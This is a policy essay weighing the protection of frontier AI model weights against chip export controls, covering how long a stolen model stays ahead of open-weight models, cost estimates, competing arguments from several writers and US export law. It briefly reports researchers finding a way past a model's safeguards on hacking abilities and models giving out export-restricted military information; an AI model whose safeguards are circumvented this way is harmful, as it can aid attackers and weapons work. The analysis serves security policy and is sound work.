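With a three-month lead from each theft, a thief who steals one model a year is ahead of open-weight models for a quarter of the time, and a thief who steals one every three months is always ahead. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were also roughly three months apart. If the thief can steal models six months before release, the lead grows to nine months, so one theft every nine months is enough to stay ahead.

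Thieves wouldn't necessarily need a new break-in to steal each new model. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for 14 months, long enough for four or five releases at Anthropic's recent pace. Successive models probably also have much in common, so the second stolen model would take less time to set up than the first.

Repeated theft also saves more training compute each time, because training runs keep growing. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a state that needs 69 days to train the example model on 100,000 chips would need nearly five years to train a model from two years later on the same chips. By stealing each generation, it would keep up with models it was less and less able to train itself. But it would still have only 100,000 chips to run them on, and it would start to fall behind as soon as it lost access to new weights.

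A state that steals a model can lose its advantage early if someone else steals the same model. If a second state does so, the first no longer has the model to itself. If an activist steals the weights and publishes them, the open-weight lag for that model drops to zero.

### What if open releases stop?

The three-month advantage depends on companies continuing to give away models that are nearly as good as the best. Few companies do this, and most of them are Chinese. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most heavily used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Seven of the eight came from China. These companies could stop at any time. Alibaba already offers some stronger models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a paid service, according to Epoch AI's records. Governments could also stop them. Mozilla reports that the US government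 debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

Even a modest change in the lag matters, because a thief's advantage on release day is the lag minus the month of setting up. If the lag doubled from four months to eight, the advantage would more than double, from three months to seven. If the lag halved to two months, as it might if the pattern found by Cloutier and colleagues continues, the advantage would shrink to one month. Anything that slows open-weight developers down, including successful measures against distillation, makes stolen weights more valuable.

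If open releases stopped altogether, the stolen model would stay ahead of the best free one indefinitely. A lab without access to frontier models would then have to train its own. With 10,000 chips, it could train a model equal to the example model in about 19 months, so a thief with the same number of chips would have an advantage for about 18 months after setting up the stolen copy. That estimate may be too low because it assumes that better training methods keep becoming public, and companies that stopped publishing their weights would probably publish less about their methods too.

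## Should governments put guarding weights ahead of restricting chips?

Whether governments should put guarding weights first depends on whom they are trying to stop. A criminal group can do most of what it wants with a hundred chips, so guarding the weights is the only practical way to keep a frontier model out of its hands. China trains its own models, and restricting its chips limits both how good those models are and how widely it can use them. A government concerned about China has reason to guard weights and restrict chips, since each measure works better alongside the other.

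### How the two measures interact

The table shows what three kinds of actor could do if frontier weights were safe or stolen and chips were restricted or plentiful. "Restricted" means roughly the US rules of late 2026, and "plentiful" means that anyone can buy or rent as many chips as they can pay for. The numbers of agents are based on 2.5 agents per chip, as before.

| | Criminal group | Chip-poor state, such as Russia | China |
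|---|---|---|---|
| Weights safe, chips restricted | Runs free models, a few months behind the frontier | Runs free models, with chips for up to 25,000 agents | Trains its own models, a few months behind, and can't run them as widely as it would like |
| Weights safe, chips plentiful | No change | Runs free models as widely as it can afford | Can probably train frontier models and run them across its economy |
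| Weights stolen, chips restricted | Has a frontier model for a few attacks at a time | Has a frontier model for spying and hacking | Has a frontier model for up to 2.5 million agents, then starts to fall behind again |
| Weights stolen, chips plentiful | No change | Has a frontier model for as much work as it can afford | Draws level at once and may stay level |

Chip controls don't affect the criminal group, which can't afford enough chips for the controls to matter. Guarding weights limits how good a model a chip-poor state can use, while restricting chips limits how much work the model can do. If chips were freely on sale, Russia could buy about 25,000 of them, with their servers, for $1 billion, which is perhaps more than it has now.

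China can get a frontier model by training one or by stealing one. Suppose these routes are independent and each has a 50% chance of succeeding in a given year. Suppose also that chip controls cut the chance of training one to 10%, and that better security cuts the chance of stealing one to 10%. These numbers are invented.

| Measures in place | Chance that China gets a frontier model |
|---|---|
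| Neither | 75% |
| Chip controls only | 55% |
| Weight security only | 55% |
| Both | 19% |

The first measure lowers the chance by 20 percentage points and the second by another 36, because the second closes the only remaining route. If distillation gave China a third route with an independent 50% chance of success, the overall chance would still be about 60% with both measures in place. But to run a frontier model on a large scale, China would need both the weights and the chips, so a government that wanted to prevent only that could block either one.

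US officials made a similar argument for controlling both weights and chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. They reasoned that a hostile state might rebuild a model's architecture and code, but would then need either the weights or thousands of advanced chips to train its own. They also warned that sending models or chips abroad, even to allies, gives thieves more places to target.

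Restricting chips also makes weights more tempting to steal, because a theft saves more training time for a state with fewer chips. Controls that slow Chinese labs would keep stolen weights valuable for longer, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese and would take longer to catch up with the frontier.

Guarding weights does not stop a lab from using a model that is free to download, and it does little to stop one from paying for access to a model and training its own on the outputs.

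### How each measure fails

Smuggling 5% of the chips a country wants gives it only 5% of the computing power, but a thief who steals a model's weights once gets the whole model and can copy it for anyone. Dean's standard for a secure company, a 95% chance of keeping out an attacker for two months, therefore leaves a substantial risk over several years. If the attacker kept trying and the risk stayed the same, the company would have a 74% chance of getting through one year without a theft and a 40% chance of getting through three. If the chance of keeping the attacker out for two months were 99%, those figures would be 94% and 83%.

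Nobody can recall stolen weights, but their lead over free models usually lasts only months, while a smuggled chip works for years. Ten thousand smuggled H100s, each running for five years, would provide 50,000 chip-years of computing. Stealing the example model saves about 19,000 chip-years of training, which the smuggled chips would provide in under two years. By the same measure, the 50,000 to 60,000 chips in the alleged Supermicro scheme would provide 13 to 16 times as much computing as stealing the example model saves.

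The comparison somewhat understates the value of stolen weights. A thief gets the benefit of all 19,000 chip-years at once, along with the results of the developer's experiments. Chips also lose value as others add more. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a smuggled fleet's share of it would fall by about 85% in two years, while some stolen abilities, such as help with a known weapon, would lose little of their value.

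A government can correct a mistake in restricting chips more easily than one in guarding weights. Inspectors can look for a data centre because it takes up space and uses a lot of electricity. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). No comparable check would find a copied file on a foreign server, and the developer might not know that anyone had copied it.

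### Methods, weights or chips?

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American developers most urgently needed to protect their unpublished methods. He expected the breakthroughs then under way to matter more, within a few years, than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI that spring and later started an AI investment fund, so he has a financial interest in the technology's importance.

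The argument rests on how quickly methods improve. Aschenbrenner put this at about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives

compute advantage from better methods = 10^(0.5 × years ahead).

A one-year lead in methods is then equivalent to having about three times the compute, a two-year lead ten times, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He guessed that chip controls had roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. On these figures, a leak of one year's methods would offset the controls.

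The advantage Aschenbrenner predicted would require a lead of two to four years, which is hard to find in 2026. Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about four months behind closed ones. Even if methods explained all of that lag, the advantage would be a factor of about 1.5. Aschenbrenner expected the secrets to leak unless companies did much more to protect them, so this doesn't refute him. But labs also rediscover one another's ideas, hire one another's staff and distil one another's models. Guarding secrets would slow some of this, but nobody knows how much.

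Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much, but that stealing a model that could automate AI research might wipe out the American lead. He wanted work on securing weights to begin early because it would take years. AI already does a good deal of Anthropic's research, so such a model may be close. His worst case also assumes that China has enough chips to use the stolen model, and he thought China might outbuild the United States. If China had only a tenth as many chips as the United States, it would probably fall behind again.

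In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until late 2024, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what to protect. He suspects that guarding most secrets would cost too much. Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to protect, because the file is large and few people need direct access to it. A developer could keep it in a heavily guarded data centre and let only approved kinds of traffic in and out.

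The size of the file protects a model better when its data centre normally sends out little data. Suppose a data centre handles 100,000 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Its ordinary output is 1.7 terabytes a day, which adds up to the size of the whole example model in under five days. A limit on volume alone would therefore give weak protection, and the developer would also have to check what the traffic contained. An unreleased model handling 1,000 conversations would take 15 months to produce the same amount of output. A strict limit would be much more useful for such a model, and unreleased models are also the most valuable to steal.

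Brundage compares weights to the master keys behind secure websites, which companies manage to protect although billions of people rely on them. Weights are harder to protect, because a key is a short number that its owner can lock away for most of the year, while weights have to sit in the memory of thousands of working chips. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is using it, didn't yet work at the scale of the largest models. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. Both writers want governments to help protect weights.

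Brundage doesn't put weights ahead of chips, though. He can accept leaked secrets partly because a rival needs hardware to use them, and governments can control hardware. If chips were plentiful everywhere, leaked secrets would be much more dangerous and his case for concentrating on weights would be weaker. He adds that most AI hardware runs models rather than training them. Most of Anthropic's spending goes on research and development, which suggests otherwise, although a good part of that research also consists of running models.

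Toby Ord argues that run-time reasoning makes stolen weights less valuable, which more directly supports putting chip restrictions first. His argument applies mainly to a state that wants to run a model for millions of people, and much less to a group that wants a few answers. Ord is an academic philosopher with no obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

Anthropic gives priority to restricting compute. It argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, and that labs need compute to discover them. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. The argument about algorithms is only partly right, because a follower narrows the gap if it steals a method that only the leader had.

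Anthropic asks policymakers to close loopholes in chip restrictions, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. It doesn't ask for stronger security for weights, although its plan would make such security more important. If free models fell 12 to 24 months behind, someone who stole a model on release day would have an advantage for 11 to 23 months, compared with about three months today.

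The omission also suits Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and cost it little, while Anthropic would have to pay to comply with security rules. This doesn't show that Anthropic neglects security, but a government should consider which measures a company asks for and who would pay for them.

### Can chip controls decide the outcome?

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smuggling makes them hard to enforce and developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. It adds that countries also compete over how quickly people adopt AI, and smaller models may be good enough for that.

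Chatham House uses DeepSeek as its main example of a lab that has adapted to the controls. DeepSeek's models show that a lab can get close to the frontier with much less compute, though Epoch AI doubts that efficiency alone can close a tenfold gap in computing power. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a policy that keeps a rival several months behind has failed, which depends on whether it was meant to stop the rival or to gain time.

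Chatham House would like governments to use several layers of control: limits on the compute available for training, restrictions on what people can ask a model and how often, and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. A rival would find it harder to get round all three than any one of them. However, someone who steals the weights escapes the last two, since both depend on the developer or a cloud company running the model. Only the limit on compute would still affect the thief, so governments would need to add protection of the weights as a fourth layer.

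Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concedes that export controls can delay a competitor but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over one year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article recommends that the United States attract researchers and companies and keep releasing open models of its own.

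Downloads are a reasonable measure of influence over what other people build, though according to the article they don't necessarily lead to revenue or business use. They are weak evidence of which country has the model most capable of breaking into computers. Neither secure weights nor chip controls would make anybody choose an American model. But if controls delay the spread of a dangerous ability by four months, software makers can use that time to fix flaws, which is useful whoever leads in the end.

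### What the law says about weights

The United States has controlled exports of weights only briefly, and more in theory than in practice. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example model would have been well above that threshold. Companies needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would normally have refused one except for 18 allies. But companies based in the United States or one of those allies could store weights in most other places without a licence if they met security requirements.

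The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could download a better one. In effect, this wrote the open-weight lag into law. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have lost its protection after about five months, when Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it. (This assumes that Fable 5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that officials used a benchmark like Raschka's.)

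The threshold would also have become outdated. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, a developer in November 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from January 2025 with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is also far below the threshold. An American company that trained a closed model with as little compute could have sent its weights anywhere the general export rules allowed.

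An export licence requirement also can't stop theft directly, because it binds the company that sends the weights abroad and a hacker would ignore it. The rule could have helped by keeping weights out of poorly guarded foreign data centres, but it set no security standard for weights that stayed in the United States.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that the department's Bureau of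 Industry and Security removed the classification on 19 November 2026. It had been in the regulations for 22 months.

In the meantime, the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much broader restriction on two models. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

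The department eased the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its letter said that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards for future releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, the department withdrew it for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

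The order covered access to the models, while the 2025 rule had covered copies of the weights and deliberately excluded access over the internet. Mayer Brown says the order was novel both in treating a model itself as a controlled technology and in treating remote access to it as an export. The latter also contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on cloud computing. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal authority.

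*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the department often sends companies private letters requiring licences, usually for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. A letter that covered every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and that the law didn't require them to.

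The order did nothing to protect the models from theft. It took them away from paying customers and from companies using them to find flaws in their own software. Anyone who had already stolen a copy could have kept using it, while for two weeks almost no one else outside Anthropic could.

By December 2026, the United States had detailed rules on exporting chips but none specifically on exporting weights. Some other laws deal with the security of weights. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, made large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither sets a standard as specific as stopping a level 4 attacker.

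Export law may also apply to what a model writes. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers and found that all of them gave out information that export law probably restricts, in at least one category of military equipment. The testers didn't try to get round any safeguards, and they didn't build anything to check that the information was correct. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which describes the tests, argues that the developer would probably count as the exporter. Guarding weights can't prevent this kind of leak, although a developer can at least block a customer's questions.

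### What the measures cost

There are few good figures for the burden either policy imposes. Most writers describe the burden of security as a delay, because staff work more slowly when they need approval to use a model or can't discuss their work freely. Aschenbrenner uses a 10% slowdown as an example and considers it well worth accepting. Brundage gives 50% as a slowdown that no company could accept, and thinks most individual security measures would slow work much less.

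If security measures slow a developer by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If its closest rival is six months behind and steals its best model, it loses that six-month lead. The measures are therefore worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a 50% slowdown, the developer would lose six months of progress a year, as much as it would lose if the theft were certain.

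The calculation treats the lost lead as permanent, which exaggerates the damage if the rival has few chips and soon falls behind again. It also leaves out what criminals or terrorists might do with a stolen model, which could matter far more than a few months' progress.

If stricter security wasted a tenth of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure, it would cost the company about $4 billion a year at its July to September 2026 spending rate, not counting guards, equipment and extra staff. This is a rough guess at the scale of the cost for one leading company.

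Chip controls cost American companies sales. By May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell about 2.5 million more chips to Chinese buyers than BIS had approved. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, those chips would bring in $63 billion to $76 billion. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Chinese buyers had received few of the chips BIS approved, and Nvidia can sell scarce chips to other customers. In 2024 Aschenbrenner put the cost to American investors at hundreds of billions of dollars, but he didn't show how he got that figure.

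Chatham House also argues that Washington's reversals on chip restrictions make planning hard for companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which make much of the world's chips and chipmaking equipment. Security inside an American AI company doesn't create this problem for allies.

The main obstacle to better security is that a company that slows down to protect its weights bears the whole burden, while its competitors carry on at full speed and the public gets much of the benefit. Aschenbrenner would have every American developer accept the same delay. Brundage would have governments share the cost by funding confidential computing and free, well-tested software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. He also suggests tax credits for chipmakers and a government promise to consider these features when awarding contracts.

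Some security improvements are cheap enough to make whether or not guarding weights should come before restricting chips. Aschenbrenner points to secretive trading firms, which protect ideas that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. Ordinary precautions like theirs would help most against criminals and industrial spies, whom chip controls don't stop. Security against the most capable states would cost far more. Aschenbrenner thinks it would require isolated data centres, security clearances and constant testing by government hackers. Brundage doubts that AI companies could operate if everyone needed a clearance, because so many of their researchers are foreign.

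Governments can therefore adopt both chip controls and the cheaper kinds of security. But they have to decide how much to delay their own developers to keep a state like China from stealing weights. More delay is worthwhile when those developers have models that could speed up AI research or that nobody else has seen.

### Could secure weights make a race worse?

Better security might also encourage countries to take more risks to build the first very powerful model. If a rival can easily steal that model, the winner's lead will be short, so the winner gains less by coming first and the rival loses less by coming second. Suppose the winner would lead for 12 months with secure weights but for only one month if the rival stole them. If each month of lead is worth the same, security makes winning 12 times as valuable.

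This effect is plausible, but a short lead creates pressure too. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean racing at full speed. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would be less willing to regulate them. Both want the United States to lead, so they have reason to stress the benefits of a long lead. Their argument also assumes that the leader would use the extra time for safety, which no law requires. But a developer with insecure weights has less freedom to slow down, because a thief could use the pause to catch up.

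Chip controls similarly give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic sees little evidence that these efforts will soon challenge American and allied chipmakers. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips may be unable to train models much faster, however badly it wants to win. It could instead try to slow the leader down, for example by sabotaging data centres, and secure weights might make that more tempting.

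The racing argument is about states that could otherwise steal the winner's model, so it doesn't justify leaving weights within reach of criminal groups. A government that took the argument seriously could still require developers to keep out level 3 attackers now. Before paying for security against China's best hackers, it could make developers agree to spend part of any extra lead time on testing their models.
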